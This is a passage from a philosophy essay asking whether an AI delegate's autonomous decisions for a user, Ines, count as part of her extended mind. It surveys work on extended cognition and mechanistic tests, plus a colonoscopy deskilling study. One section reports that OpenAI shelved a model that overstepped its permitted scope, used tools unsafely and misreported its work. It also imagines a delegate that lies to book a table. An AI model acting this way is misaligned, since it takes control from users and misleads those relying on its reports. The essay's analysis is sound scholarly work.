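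At the shelf, though, she could catch herself, remember the doctor's advice and put the packet back. She has this ability even on days when she doesn't use it, which is a plausible reason to count the habit as something she does. When the delegate orders coffee at three in the morning, she can't stop it from placing the order, though she can cancel the order at breakfast.

A defender can point out that people cannot interrupt all their own movements either. A tennis player returning a fast serve has no time to change her mind once she begins her stroke, but the stroke is part of a game that she is following and can play differently from one point to the next. The coffee order might similarly be part of running a household, which Ines follows by reading the log. However, she mostly leaves the log unread. If she went through it every evening and corrected what she disliked, the 100 routine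 decisions would begin to resemble strokes in a game she was playing, and the defender's answer would be a good one.

The reply is much weaker for the other 50. The delegate declined the conference after comparing it with everything else in the calendar and judging that something else mattered more. Ines's habit of buying coffee grew out of her own repeated choices, but she never made this comparison, even unconsciously, unless what happens in the delegate already counts as happening in her. A defender who calls the comparison her unconscious weighing assumes that the delegate is part of her, which the appeal to unconscious action was supposed to support.

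### Feeling that an act is one's own

Ines might try to settle the matter by how the decisions feel. She sees in the log that the delegate has turned down the conference and thinks, "Yes, that was me." People can have strong feelings of this kind about technology. Neil Harbisson, who sees only in monochrome, has an implanted device that turns colours into sounds, and he feels that it is part of his body.

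But such a feeling can be mistaken about what caused an action. Researchers have studied brain-controlled wheelchairs in which an intelligent device shares control with the user. When the device does not do what she intends, she can misjudge how much control she has. Suppose a user intends to turn left and her brain signal activates the device, which then malfunctions, takes over and happens to turn left by itself. She would probably feel that she had made the turn. On Myles Brand's theory of action she did not, because he requires an intention to be the immediate cause of what a person does. That requirement may be too strict, but her feeling would be the same whether the device had followed her intention or taken over, so she could not tell from it which had happened.

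Gertler describes a more extreme case. Elsa wants to be rid of some unpleasant beliefs, so she willingly gives control of her thoughts to a demon she mistakes for a virtuous creature. From then on, he makes her believe whatever he likes. The beliefs are hers in that she has them, and nothing about them need reveal where they came from. If she read Descartes and wondered whether a demon was controlling her, she would be wondering about something outside herself. Gertler uses the case against Clark and Chalmers, whose conditions the demon seems to meet. It also shows that a person can have a thought as her own without any control over how she came to have it.

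Ines usually feels nothing when the delegate makes the 150 decisions, because she does not know it is making them. The feeling comes later, when she reads the log and finds that the delegate did what she would have done. If a friend who knew her well answered a letter in the words she would have chosen, she might recognise herself in it just as strongly. Such agreement shows that the friend or the delegate predicted her well. As the delegate's predictions improve, she will probably have the feeling more often, even if her control over the delegate stays the same.

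The absence of the feeling is also poor evidence, since people seldom feel much about locking a door. But the feeling can affect what they do next. In another of Telakivi and colleagues' examples, Sari hands her morally demanding decisions to a device. It gives her good advice, but she comes to feel that its promptings are not genuinely hers and loses the motivation to act on them. Ines, by contrast, sees less reason to open the log the more the delegate's decisions feel like her own, and without reading it she cannot correct the decisions she would have made differently.

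## Whether a delegate with goals of its own can be a part

A friend who answers a letter in the words Ines would have chosen is still not part of her. One reason is that he has purposes of his own, even if they currently include helping her. Otto's notebook has no purposes, so it can't be excluded for that reason. Ines's delegate is harder to classify because it acts by itself and may have aims that differ from hers. Even philosophers who agree that tools can extend a mind disagree about tools of this kind.

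### An extended person or a pair

Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, accept extended cognition and try to identify which AI systems extend their users. They define a cognitive extender as something outside the body, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a person to enable or improve her cognition, and whose benefit disappears when it is absent. Losing it may even leave her worse off than if she had never had it, because a skill she stopped using has faded. The definition excludes a drug that sharpens attention, which works inside the brain. It also excludes anything she has learned, because she keeps it after the teaching ends.

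Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A[E] for a person A whom E extends, which is one individual who thinks with E's help. They write A + E for a collective of the two, which may do better than either member alone even if neither thinks any differently. The distinction has practical consequences. They say, for example, that whatever A[E] creates should belong to A alone, whereas the members of a collective would share what it creates.

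The main example is translation. Someone who gives a program a whole novel and collects the result has outsourced the work. Someone who studies the program's output and picks up its better turns of phrase has internalised part of what it does. Extension lies between these, as when a person who knows a little of both languages uses the program regularly, learns where it fails, leaves the easy passages to it and corrects sentences that make no sense. The result is much better than either could produce alone.

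Hernández-Orallo and Vold, who support the idea of extension, add that E's lack of autonomy is crucial, because working with an autonomous system is collaboration rather than extension. By an autonomous system they mean one that performs tasks on its own, such as a self-driving car. Ines's delegate performs 150 tasks a week on its own. By their definition, it does not extend her when it performs those tasks, even if its aims never differ from hers.

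Her other decisions fall elsewhere on their scale. Of the 40 drafts, the ones she rewrites are near the centre and the ones she approves unchanged are closer to outsourcing. The 10 decisions she makes without the delegate are not on the scale unless she has learned something from it. If she writes more tactfully to her brother because she has seen how the delegate handles difficult clients, she has internalised a little of its work.

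A defender might object to sorting the decisions one by one. The translator leaves easy passages to the program, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold still regard her as an extended person. Ines leaves the easy decisions to her delegate, so perhaps the whole week counts as her extended work. But the translator works on a single text, and she may notice a bad sentence in an easy passage when she reads it through. Ines could catch mistakes the same way by reading the log, but she mostly doesn't read it.

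Acting alone is also a strange reason for excluding something from a mind. While Ines sleeps, her brain strengthens some of the day's memories, and nobody calls this a collaboration between Ines and her brain. A functionalist who thinks location is irrelevant cannot exclude the delegate merely because it works unattended. Hernández-Orallo and Vold want developers and regulators to treat extenders differently from autonomous machines. Asking who performs the task is sensible for that purpose, but less helpful for deciding what is part of a person's mind.

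Having separate goals is different from working alone, and would be a better reason to deny that a delegate is a part. The processes that strengthen memories work alone but have no goals of their own, while an adviser who speaks only when Ines asks may have many goals.

### Clay that anticipates the potter

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that working with generative AI is closer to social cognition than to using a notebook, though not the same as either. In their opening example, a conference speaker calls the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring and wants to criticize his writing, but cannot find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker gratefully finishes the sentence with it. The opinion is the speaker's own, although the colleague supplied the word.

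They call a process midtended when another source's contributions become constitutive of a person's intentional production of something, and she keeps some sense of authorship over the result. The source can be a machine or a human, and one of their examples is jazz musicians improvising together. This definition allows one agent to contribute part of what another agent intentionally does.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo do not think that generative AI is an agent. They compare it to clay that starts to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands. The AI's output has the structure of purposeful work because its training data came from people with purposes, much as road signs direct traffic without having purposes of their own. On their view, the delegate takes a more active part than a notebook but is not a second agent.

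They also grade these processes by how finely the contributions are mixed. Two parties who exchange complete pieces of work, such as whole emails, are having a conversation, even if one of them is a machine. In midtended work, they combine smaller units, such as words within a sentence. Most of Ines's 40 drafts are therefore conversation, because the delegate gives her a complete reply and she returns it with corrections. If it completed her sentences as she typed, the letter would be midtended. The 150 do not qualify as midtended, since she has no sense of authorship over a refusal she does not know about.

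This standard is stricter than Hernández-Orallo and Vold's, which most of the 40 would probably meet. But it relies on a sense of authorship, which can be wrong, as it was for the wheelchair user who felt that she had made the turn.

### When other people do some of the thinking

If the delegate did have its own goals, it might still contribute to Ines's thinking the way other people do. Gallagher argues in *The socially extended mind* that cognition can extend into social institutions such as the legal system. He imagines Alexis, who has to judge whether a claim is legitimate. In one version, she weighs the evidence by her own sense of fairness. In another, experts tell her which questions to consider. In a third, they also give her the possible answers and rules for choosing among them.

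Gallagher thinks Alexis's cognition is socially extended in all three versions, since even in the first, someone else gave her the evidence and set the task. The experts presumably have opinions and ambitions of their own, but these do not prevent their work from contributing to her judgment.

Gallagher accepts that some influences are only causal. In a study of judges, the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent to nearly zero during a session, and returned to about 65 per cent after a food break. Hunger may have affected the rulings, but a judge can make a legal ruling whether or not she has eaten. Gallagher regards rules of evidence and legal procedures as constitutive because, he says, a ruling made without them would not be a legal ruling.

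By this test, the delegate looks more like the judge's lunch than like the law. Ines declined invitations for years before she had a delegate, and a refusal is the same kind of act with or without one. The test also counts too many things as parts. A woman could not be a widow without her husband's death, but his death, perhaps on another continent, is not part of her. Similarly, the rules of evidence may make Alexis's conclusion a legal judgment without being part of her thinking.

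Gallagher does remove one obstacle for the 40 drafts. Clark and Chalmers required automatic endorsement, but Ines's careful reading seems to rule that out. He replies that critical scrutiny is a cognitive process, so it is odd to exclude something from cognition for involving it. He also holds that an institution belongs to a person's cognitive processes only while she is engaged with it in the right way. Ines is engaged with the drafts, but not with the 150 decisions.

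Even where Gallagher is right, Alexis and the experts may belong to one system without either being part of the other, like the nerve and muscle in Piredda's example. Gallagher himself says that digging extends from a person's muscles across the shovel and into the ground, although the shovel does not become a muscle.

### One unit or two

Adams and Maher take from the philosopher John Haugeland a test for when separate things form a single unit. They do so when they exchange a lot of information with one another and communicate with other units in a simplified form. A philosophy department with offices all over a campus is still one department because its members work things out together, for instance in a long meeting about whom to hire, and then send the dean's office a short report of the result.

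Ines's work on a difficult draft resembles the hiring meeting, and the log resembles the report to the dean. By this measure, she and the delegate might form one unit when they work on the client's letter and two when the delegate moves her dental appointment. Adams and Maher would not find this strange, since they point out that a brigade may fight one battle as a self-contained unit and another as part of a larger force. They accuse critics of assuming that anything that sometimes works alone must always work alone.

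Evidence from brain surgery gives some support to the idea that something can be part of a person even if it is able to pursue aims separately. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Some patients have afterwards found one hand undoing what the other had just done, for example by unfastening a button. Researchers disagree about whether such a patient has two minds. But if each half can pursue an aim when separated, each had some of that ability while it was part of one person.

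So having goals of its own would not by itself prevent a delegate from being part of Ines, but the two would have to be linked far more closely than they are. The halves of an intact brain constantly exchange information while a person acts, whereas Ines learns of a declined invitation from a line in a log, if at all.

Rupert's argument from simplicity is a further obstacle, because it applies to groups as well as tools. If what each member of the department thought and said at the meeting explains whom they hired, adding a departmental mind explains nothing more. A defender would need to find something Ines and the delegate do together that could not be explained by describing the two of them and their messages.

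### Who corrects the mistakes

Dense exchange is not enough for Adams and Maher either. A bungee jumper and his cord affect each other throughout the jump, as a thermostat and a room do, but none of his thinking takes place in the cord. Adams and Maher's further requirement, that the whole system take responsibility for what it does with meanings, has three levels, and they argue that Otto and his notebook meet all of them:

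- Otto goes to 11 East 53rd Street, as the notebook says, and the museum isn't there. He telephones, learns that it is at 11 West 53rd Street, and corrects the entry.
- He notices that the notes he makes when drunk keep misleading him, so he changes how he takes notes.
- He develops a tremor that makes his writing illegible, and gives up the notebook altogether.

The system has to care about getting things right at each level. A critic will object that Otto, not his notebook, does all the caring. Adams and Maher reply that Inga's memories do not take responsibility for anything by themselves either, yet are still part of her mind.

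The answer works for a notebook because Otto has to make every correction himself. Suppose Ines's delegate sends a form to her old dentist. If she notices, corrects the address and tells the delegate to check addresses against recent mail, she and the delegate resemble Otto and his notebook. But a capable delegate might read the surgery's reply, correct the address and start checking the others before she wakes up. In that case, Ines has contributed nothing to the first two levels. As a delegate gets better at supervising its own work, it looks more like a responsible system in its own right, and there is less reason to look for one that includes Ines.

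Ines still has the third level because she can stop using a delegate, but an employer has the same power over a secretary. Adams and Maher also require caring about being right, and it is doubtful whether a delegate that corrects an address cares about this or has only undergone training that makes such corrections likely.

They ask when a thinker can form a new cognitive system with something, such as a notebook, that never works as a cognitive system on its own. A delegate might work as one on its own, so their account may not apply to it. They also suggest that it may be a mistake, inherited from Descartes, to assume that each mind belongs to only one person. If so, there may be no answer to whose mind declined the conference, which would not help Ines find out whether she declined it.

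### Evidence of separate goals

In a modest sense, a delegate has a goal if it works towards some outcome and tries another way when the first one fails. It need not feel or understand anything. Most delegates have goals in this sense, since their principals give them tasks. It is harder to tell whether a delegate has goals that its principal does not share.

A delegate's disagreement with Ines's wishes is weak evidence that it has goals of its own. Suppose it keeps declining invitations from an old friend she wants to see. It may only lack information about the friendship, because they usually talk by telephone. One correction should then solve the problem. If the delegate instead found new reasons to refuse him after being corrected, such as the travel time, ignorance would no longer explain the pattern. But people's habits and cravings can also survive correction, and these are part of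 them.

Sometimes the goal a delegate pursues belongs to somebody else. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner who wears AI glasses and hesitates over the wine. A voice suggests a white that suits the fish and her tastes, and the winemaker has paid for the recommendation. She might have chosen that wine herself, or either of two others on the list. The company that runs the glasses wants to sell wine, so we don't need to suppose that the glasses do. The glasses are coupled to that company as well as to the diner, so Clark's question of which system a part belongs to has two possible answers.

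Such influence is hard to detect. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo note that a provider could tune a model both to a person's whole history and to its own commercial goals, and that the model's close fit with her tastes could make the commercial tuning harder to see. In *The Internet Extended Person*, Clowes (2020) uses the term "doppelgangers" for systems that people use as though they were part of themselves but that subtly undermine them. He contrasts these with exoselves, which really do help to make someone the person she is.

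Clowes argues that a highly autonomous system may be better regarded as an outside influence on its user's will if she neither notices what it does nor can shape it. In his view, the deciding factor is whether she can regulate the system, and autonomy matters largely because it can make this harder. Ines can regulate a delegate that works alone if she can find out what it does and why.

A delegate that exceeds its authority seems to offer clearer evidence of separate goals. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports the reasons that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave in an interview. In internal tests, the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even where this might be unsafe. It was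 also less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done.

Overstepping its scope does not clearly show that a model has separate goals. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", in which it gives up when a task becomes difficult. A model that oversteps out of persistence may be pursuing the user's goal by means she has not allowed. Suppose Ines asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the delegate gets one by claiming that she is a food critic. It has got her the dinner she wanted but ignored her wish not to lie. We could say that it has a goal of its own, finishing the task, or that it has weighed her wishes badly.

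Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that, in tests by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and then took it anyway, for instance because it judged the action harmless. Ignorance of the limit cannot explain this. But the tests were simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised them as simulations.

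A defender could compare this to weakness of will. People often do what they have just told themselves not to do, and nobody concludes that a second person is responsible. The comparison works only if whoever gives the instructions and whatever breaks them are already one agent. That is true of a dieter who breaks her own resolution, but the model was breaking instructions that someone else had given it.

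For Ines, the misreporting would matter more than the overstepping. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model also fell short in how it "communicates back to the user" about its work. A defender's best argument for treating the routine decisions as Ines's own was that she could follow them in the log and correct what she disliked. If her delegate had this fault, she could read the whole log and still not know what it had done. She would have to check with the shop or the dentist, as she might if she had stopped trusting an employee.

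### A perfectly loyal delegate

Suppose Ines's delegate has none of these faults. It serves no one else's interests, stays within its authority, reports honestly and always does what she would have wanted. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition would still exclude it from her mind when it makes the 150 decisions, because it makes them on its own, but that was a poor reason for excluding anything from a mind. It is less clear whether complete agreement about goals would make Ines and the delegate one agent.

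Agreement is not enough to make one person part of another. Two campaigners who want the same candidate to win, for the same reasons, are still two people, and would be even if they agreed about everything else.

It is also unclear whether a loyal delegate shares Ines's goals. She wants a free evening, whereas the delegate's goal is for her to get what she wants. These goals usually lead to the same action, but they differ when her wishes conflict. Suppose an invitation arrives for Thursday, and she wants both to see her friends and to finish a novel. Ines can settle this by making up her mind, perhaps in a way she would not have predicted. The delegate has to work out which wish she would put first. Even if it were right every time, it would be predicting her decisions rather than making them.

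Noller could avoid this problem by denying that the delegate has any goals, and so could Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo. The only goals would then be Ines's, and there would be no second agent for her to agree with. This removes one reason to deny that the delegate is part of Ines, but it gives no reason to think that it is, since an umbrella has no goals either and is not part of its owner.

The defender's best remaining argument is that Ines also predicts her own wishes. When she packs for a holiday, she guesses what she will want to wear, and nobody thinks one agent is packing for another. If the delegate's predictions depended on her wishes as closely as her own predictions do, it might seem arbitrary to call the delegate's predictions someone else's.

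At present, a delegate lacks quick access to its user's decisions. Suppose Ines decides to go to more conferences. When she later thinks about her plans, she can start from that decision without being told about it. Her delegate goes on declining conference invitations until she mentions the change or it notices a hint in her mail, so it learns of her decision much as a friend would. A more loyal delegate would have the same problem, since loyalty would not give it quick access to her decisions. If a future device passed them on as directly as one part of her brain does to another, there would be much less reason to count Ines and her delegate as two.

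## Whether a test can tell constitution from dependence

Researchers could measure how quickly a delegate picks up its principal's changes of mind. Some philosophers hope experiments can also settle whether a tool is part of a mind, without anyone first having to say what makes a process cognitive. They have mostly relied on a test that the philosopher Carl Craver set out in 2007 to describe how biologists identify the working parts of a mechanism.

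### Craver's test

Craver's mutual manipulability test requires that the component's activity be part of the activity of the whole, and that experimenters be able to change each by changing the other. A bottom-up experiment changes the component and looks for an effect on the whole. A top-down experiment sets the whole to work on a task and looks for an effect on the component.

Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, gives an example from research on touch. In the 1960s, researchers applied vibrations to monkeys' skin and found neurons in the cortex that fired in time with them. In 1998, another team trained monkeys to compare two vibrations, then replaced one of them with electrical pulses sent straight to those neurons. The monkeys did as well as before. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the neurons are components of the mechanism for telling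 vibrations apart.

Kaplan proposes using the same test to find the boundaries of cognition. Its main attraction is that it excludes background conditions. Changes in gravity affect how accurately people reach for an object, but reaching doesn't change gravity. Similarly, a gecko grips some surfaces better than others, but its grip doesn't change the surface. The test can still include things outside the body. A bluefin tuna swims much faster than its muscles alone should allow, partly by using swirls of water that it makes with its tail. Because the swirls and the swimming affect each other, Kaplan counts the swirls as components of the tuna's swimming mechanism.

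For cognition, Kaplan uses an experiment in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. They kept looking back at the pattern instead of memorising it, and they took about three times as long when they had to keep their eyes still. The task changes the eye movements, and preventing the eye movements changes how people do the task. Kaplan thinks Otto's notebook would probably pass the test too. If the entry were wrong, Otto would walk to the wrong street, and giving him something to remember would lead him to write in the notebook. In the museum story itself, however, Otto only reads the entry, which doesn't change.

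*Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, a short research proposal, applies the test to people who use AI. In the bottom-up experiment, researchers alter the model's memory, context or training and check whether the person reasons differently. In the top-down experiment, they alter the person's goals or prompts and check whether the model responds differently. Ines's delegate would easily pass both, but so would a colleague whose advice changes with Ines's aims and affects what she thinks. The proposal describes positive results in both experiments as evidence of two-way causal coupling, and adds a separate measure of how well integrated the person and the system are.

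### What the test takes for granted

Kaplan's version leaves out Craver's requirement that the component be part of the whole. Krickel shows why the requirement matters in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*. Being tired makes people sleep, and sleeping makes them less tired, so each can change the other, but neither is part of the other. Without the requirement, we are again inferring parts from causal contact, which Adams and Aizawa call a fallacy.

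Baumgartner and Wilutzky object in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?* that, with the requirement restored, the test seems to assume what it was supposed to discover. Krickel replies that Craver's requirement is weak, because it counts a component's activity as part of a larger activity if it happens within the same region of space and time. When a mouse swims through a maze, its digestion is part of its swimming in this sense, though nobody thinks digestion helps it find the way out. Critics can therefore accept that a tool is a part in this sense without accepting that it is part of anyone's thinking.

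This is a good reply about eye movements, which happen where and when a person is copying the blocks. It is less helpful for a delegate that runs in a data centre and declines an invitation while Ines is in bed. The delegate's work happens within the region of her activity only if her activity already includes what goes on in the data centre. When she revises a draft, she is at least doing something at the time, and the delegate's work might be part of it.

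Another difficulty is that nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts. A conductor cannot make an orchestra louder without making some of the players louder. In an ideal causal experiment, the researcher changes one thing and checks whether another changes, without acting on the second directly. A top-down experiment can never meet this standard, because whatever changes the whole also changes a part directly. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed". Baumgartner and Wilutzky point out that Craver's test, read strictly, would exclude neurons as well as notebooks, so thinking would happen neither inside the brain nor outside it.

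Baumgartner and Wilutzky consider a looser test that permits fat-handed interventions, but its results are ambiguous. Suppose Ines announces that she wants more quiet evenings, and both her planning and the delegate's sorting of invitations change. The sorting may be part of her planning, or the announcement may have affected two separate things. To rule out the second explanation, a researcher would have to show that every possible way of changing her planning also changes something in the delegate, which no series of experiments could do. They conclude that experiments can show that a process is not a constituent of cognition but can never show that it is. They call where to draw the boundary "an inherently pragmatic matter", to be decided by which account is simpler or explains and predicts more.

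Krickel tries to save the test by dividing an activity into stages. An earlier stage affects the component, and the component then affects a later stage, so both experiments test ordinary causes and effects. Ines's 40 drafts fit this well. She reads a client's complaint and tells the delegate what she wants, the delegate writes a reply, and she revises it. In the 150 decisions that the delegate takes alone, the only stages that involve her are the instructions she gave long ago and the log she mostly does not read.

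Even then, Krickel does not think passing the test is enough. People move their arms when they copy blocks with a mouse, and the arm movements pass, but nobody thinks they show that the mind extends beyond the brain. She therefore adds that a cognitive component must be involved however researchers test the ability. Arm movements fail this requirement, because people would not need them if they copied the pattern by describing it aloud. Gestures may do better, since people gesture on the telephone and in the dark, and gesture more when a problem is harder.

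By this standard, the delegate is not a cognitive component of Ines's ability to decide about invitations, because she can answer without it when a friend invites her in person.

Kirchhoff (2017), in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, questions the notion of constitution that Craver's test usually relies on. On that notion, constitution links a whole to its parts at a single moment, whereas causes take time to have their effects. Kirchhoff prefers to treat it as a test for continuous reciprocal causation, in which things constantly affect one another. He argues that such causation can itself be constitutive, so a causal factor can, in the right circumstances, be a constituent of cognition.

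If Kirchhoff is right, critics cannot reject a proposed part of the mind merely because it is causally connected to the person. But much depends on what the right circumstances are, since two people arguing also affect each other continuously. Kirchhoff's notion suits the drafts better than the 150 routine decisions, because Ines and her delegate take turns on a draft but may exchange nothing for hours while it handles the decisions.

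### Zhao's three criteria

Zhao proposes a test designed for AI. According to gradual cognitive externalization, Zhao's name for the theory, a system that models how someone thinks becomes part of that person's thinking when it meets three criteria:

- Bidirectional adaptation: the system learns how this particular user makes decisions, and the user's thinking adapts to this particular system. Zhao proposes a minimum of six months.
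- Functional equivalence: judges cannot tell the system's output from the user's own, it copes with new situations about as consistently as the user does, and its internal representations are organised in a similar way.
- Causal coupling: changing the system's state changes what the user goes on to think or do.

Zhao measures the first of these by mutual information, which is how much you can learn about the state of one thing from the state of another. The amount must exceed a threshold, which Zhao would set by measuring pairs of human collaborators doing the same task. But human collaborators are not normally parts of each other, so exceeding that threshold would not show that a system had become part of its user.

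Zhao expresses causal coupling as a formula:

P(Hₜ₊₁ | do(Aₜ := a′)) ≠ P(Hₜ₊₁)

Here A is the state of the AI system, H is the state of the human, and t is the time. The "do" means that someone deliberately sets the system to a state, a′, instead of waiting for it to get there. The condition holds if this intervention changes the probability of what the person thinks or does next. This is better evidence than a correlation, because two neighbours may carry umbrellas on the same days only because it rains on both, and giving one an umbrella would not make the other carry one.

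A persuasive friend also satisfies the formula. Suppose the chance that Ines will apply for a new job is 0.3. A researcher asks the friend to encourage her, and the chance rises to 0.5. The intervention on the friend has changed the probability of her next action, but he has not become part of her. Zhao adds that the influence must be personalised, so that it affects this user differently from other people. The friend meets this condition too if he knows Ines responds to teasing, not flattery.

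Zhao requires all three criteria together. This excludes a thermostat, which can't handle unfamiliar situations and has nothing inside it that resembles how its owner thinks about temperature. The friend is harder to exclude. He and Ines may have adapted to each other over thirty years, and he may be able to write a letter that her brother would take for hers, or guess what she would do in a situation neither has faced. A defender of the criteria could accept that such a friend is part of her mind, since Clark and Chalmers allowed that one person's beliefs might lie partly in another. Anyone who finds that implausible has reason to doubt that the criteria are enough.

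Zhao also considers the objection that an accurate model of a thing is not the thing, as a weather model is not the weather. Zhao replies that a weather model is outside the atmosphere, whereas an AI system in constant exchange with its user is inside the process it models. But a program could affect the weather and be affected by it without being weather. If the authorities seeded clouds whenever the program predicted a drought, its predictions would affect the rain, and the rain would affect its next prediction.

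### A score that leaves out the person

To measure how much of someone's thinking a system can do, Zhao defines an externalization ratio:

E(t) = Σ wᵢ φ(cᵢ, Aₜ) ÷ Σ wᵢ φ(cᵢ, H₀)

Each c is a cognitive function, such as planning or writing in one's own style. The score φ, from 0 to 1, measures how fully a person or system performs the function in behavioural tests. The first sum uses the AI system's scores at time t, and the second uses the person's scores before she had the system. The weights, w, depend on how often she uses each function and how much its results matter in her daily life.

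Suppose planning has a weight of 0.5 for Ines, correspondence 0.3, and judging what her family and friends need 0.2. The delegate scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on these, and Ines scored 1 on all three beforehand. The first sum is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.69 and the second is 1, so E(t) is 0.69.

Zhao divides systems into five levels, partly by this ratio:

| Level | Name | Zhao's example | E(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
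| 0 | Static | Notebook | Below 0.2 |
| 1 | Reactive | Spell-checker | Below 0.2 |
| 2 | Coupled | Personal AI assistant | 0.2 to below 0.5 |
| 3 | Substitutive | Predictive scheduling | 0.5 or more |
| 4 | Integrated | AI covering many areas of life (conjectural) | 0.5 or more |

Systems at levels 0 and 1 are only tools, and from level 2 upwards they begin to be components of the user's thinking. Zhao builds on Clark and Chalmers, but a notebook is at level 0, so the best-known example of an extended mind would be only a tool.

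With a ratio of 0.69, Ines's delegate is in the range for level 3. Systems at that level are supposed to be functionally equivalent to their users in at least one area, but an average cannot guarantee this. In Zhao's worked example, a system must come within 8 per cent of the human score. If the same tolerance applied to planning, the delegate would need 0.92, but it has only 0.9. It would therefore be in the range for level 3 without matching Ines in any area.

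A more serious problem is that the ratio doesn't depend on anything Ines does now, because the first sum concerns only the AI system and the second only Ines before she had it. If she revised every letter one week and did nothing the next, the delegate would score 0.69 both times. We therefore can't use a high ratio to distinguish a system that extends her thinking from one that has replaced it.

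Besides the ratio, Zhao's higher levels require mutual adaptation and causal coupling, but the friend can meet those requirements too. Zhao's notation allows a better measure, which would compare the delegate working alone with the delegate and Ines working together. If the delegate's letters scored 0.6 without her and 0.9 with her, she would clearly be contributing. If its planning scored 0.9 either way, there would be no sign that she was. Even this comparison would measure only how much she took part, because a human co-author could improve her letters just as much.

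Zhao describes a connected system as an extension of the user, not a copy, but accepts that severing the connection would make it an "autonomous replica" able to perform the person's cognitive functions. Suppose someone cuts the delegate off from Ines on Monday, and it declines that week's invitations exactly as it would have if still connected. This suggests that it did not need her when it made such decisions before.

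If the delegate kept pursuing Ines's aim after being cut off from her, that would not prove it was never part of her, because half a brain can also pursue an aim after surgeons separate it from the other half. But the two halves constantly exchanged information before the operation, whereas the delegate might work just as well without Ines until her wishes changed.

### Zhao's challenge to the critics

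Zhao argues that a system which meets all three criteria lacks nothing that matters. If real thinking has a further ingredient that affects what people do, the ingredient will show in their behaviour, and the system can eventually learn it. An ingredient with no such effect plays no part in how thinking works. Zhao challenges critics to name an observable, testable property that distinguishes such a system from a genuine extension of the mind, and concludes that the distinction is empirically empty if they can't.

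This is a reasonable demand, especially of critics who appeal to something about human thought that no test could reveal. But Zhao's argument is about whether the system can do what a thinker does. A critic can accept that it can and still ask whose thinking it is. Ines's friend has everything that thinking requires, hidden or not, and that doesn't make his thoughts hers.

Critics can also point out that when Ines decides to go to more conferences, the delegate keeps declining invitations until it learns of her decision. Researchers could track many such changes of mind and compare how soon her own answers and the delegate's decisions change. A delay in one case would prove little, because habits can also lag behind a change of mind. But if the delegate's decisions never changed until some message reached it, that would be a measurable difference between the delegate and most of what goes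 on in her head. Zhao's criteria do not exclude such a delegate.

If there were no observable difference, Zhao's claim that AI systems turn from models of a person into parts of one would be as empty as its denial. It is also not obvious that the critics have to prove their case. Wheeler (2013) defends extended cognition, but in *Is Cognition Embedded or Extended?* he treats the embedded view as the default and puts the burden of proof on his own side.

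Zhao lists observations that would refute the theory, including a lasting plateau in how well AI systems predict their users, or a lack of any adaptation by the users. But these would not distinguish an AI that is part of its user from one that the user only works with. An excellent human secretary also learns to predict her employer, and the employer adapts to her.

### Taking the tool away

Another experiment is to take the tool away and see what the person can still do. Clark and Chalmers observed that removing the external component makes a person less competent, as removing part of the brain would. Zhao also expects losing a well-integrated system to do more harm than switching between equivalent tools.

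It is unsurprising if a person does worse without the tool than she did with it, since people also can't reach as high without a ladder. But if she does worse than she did before she ever had the tool, that suggests something about her has changed.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a change among doctors who use a camera to search the colon for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that the study took place at four centres in Poland between September 2021 and March 2022, and that the centres began using AI routinely in late 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after routine use began. The study included more than 1,400 of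 these colonoscopies, and the doctors were experienced, according to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*.

The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards, when working without it. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In an analysis that also included the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower after the centres introduced AI.

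The study was observational, and the patients examined before and after were different people. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings. A change in the doctors' workload, for instance, could have had a similar effect. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk did not expect the result and suggested that relying too much on AI was part of the cause. The comparison does not show how long the fall would last, or whether doctors would recover their skill after a few months without AI.

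Even if AI did cause the fall, the result fits both views of the mind. If the AI had become part of how the doctors searched, removing it would leave an incomplete system whose remaining parts might have adapted to working with it. If the doctors only depended on it, they would have had less practice at searching carefully by themselves, and unpractised skills fade. Similarly, people who marry a good cook may forget how to cook, but nobody concludes from this that the cook was part of them. If Ines lost her delegate and missed three appointments in a week, both Clark and Rupert could explain it.

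Zhao recognises that loss of skill could also explain changes in AI users, and proposes measuring how well the person and the system do together. If they do at least as well as the person once did alone, Zhao takes the skill to have moved into the larger system. If both the person and the pair do worse on new problems, the skill has been lost. Digital Health notes that many trials have found that AI helps doctors detect adenomas, so on this test their skill may have moved rather than disappeared. But a doctor who sends every scan to a specialist may also get better results than before while losing the ability to read scans. Zhao's test distinguishes good arrangements from bad ones, but either kind could consist of two separate parties.

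### What else to look for, and how much is about words

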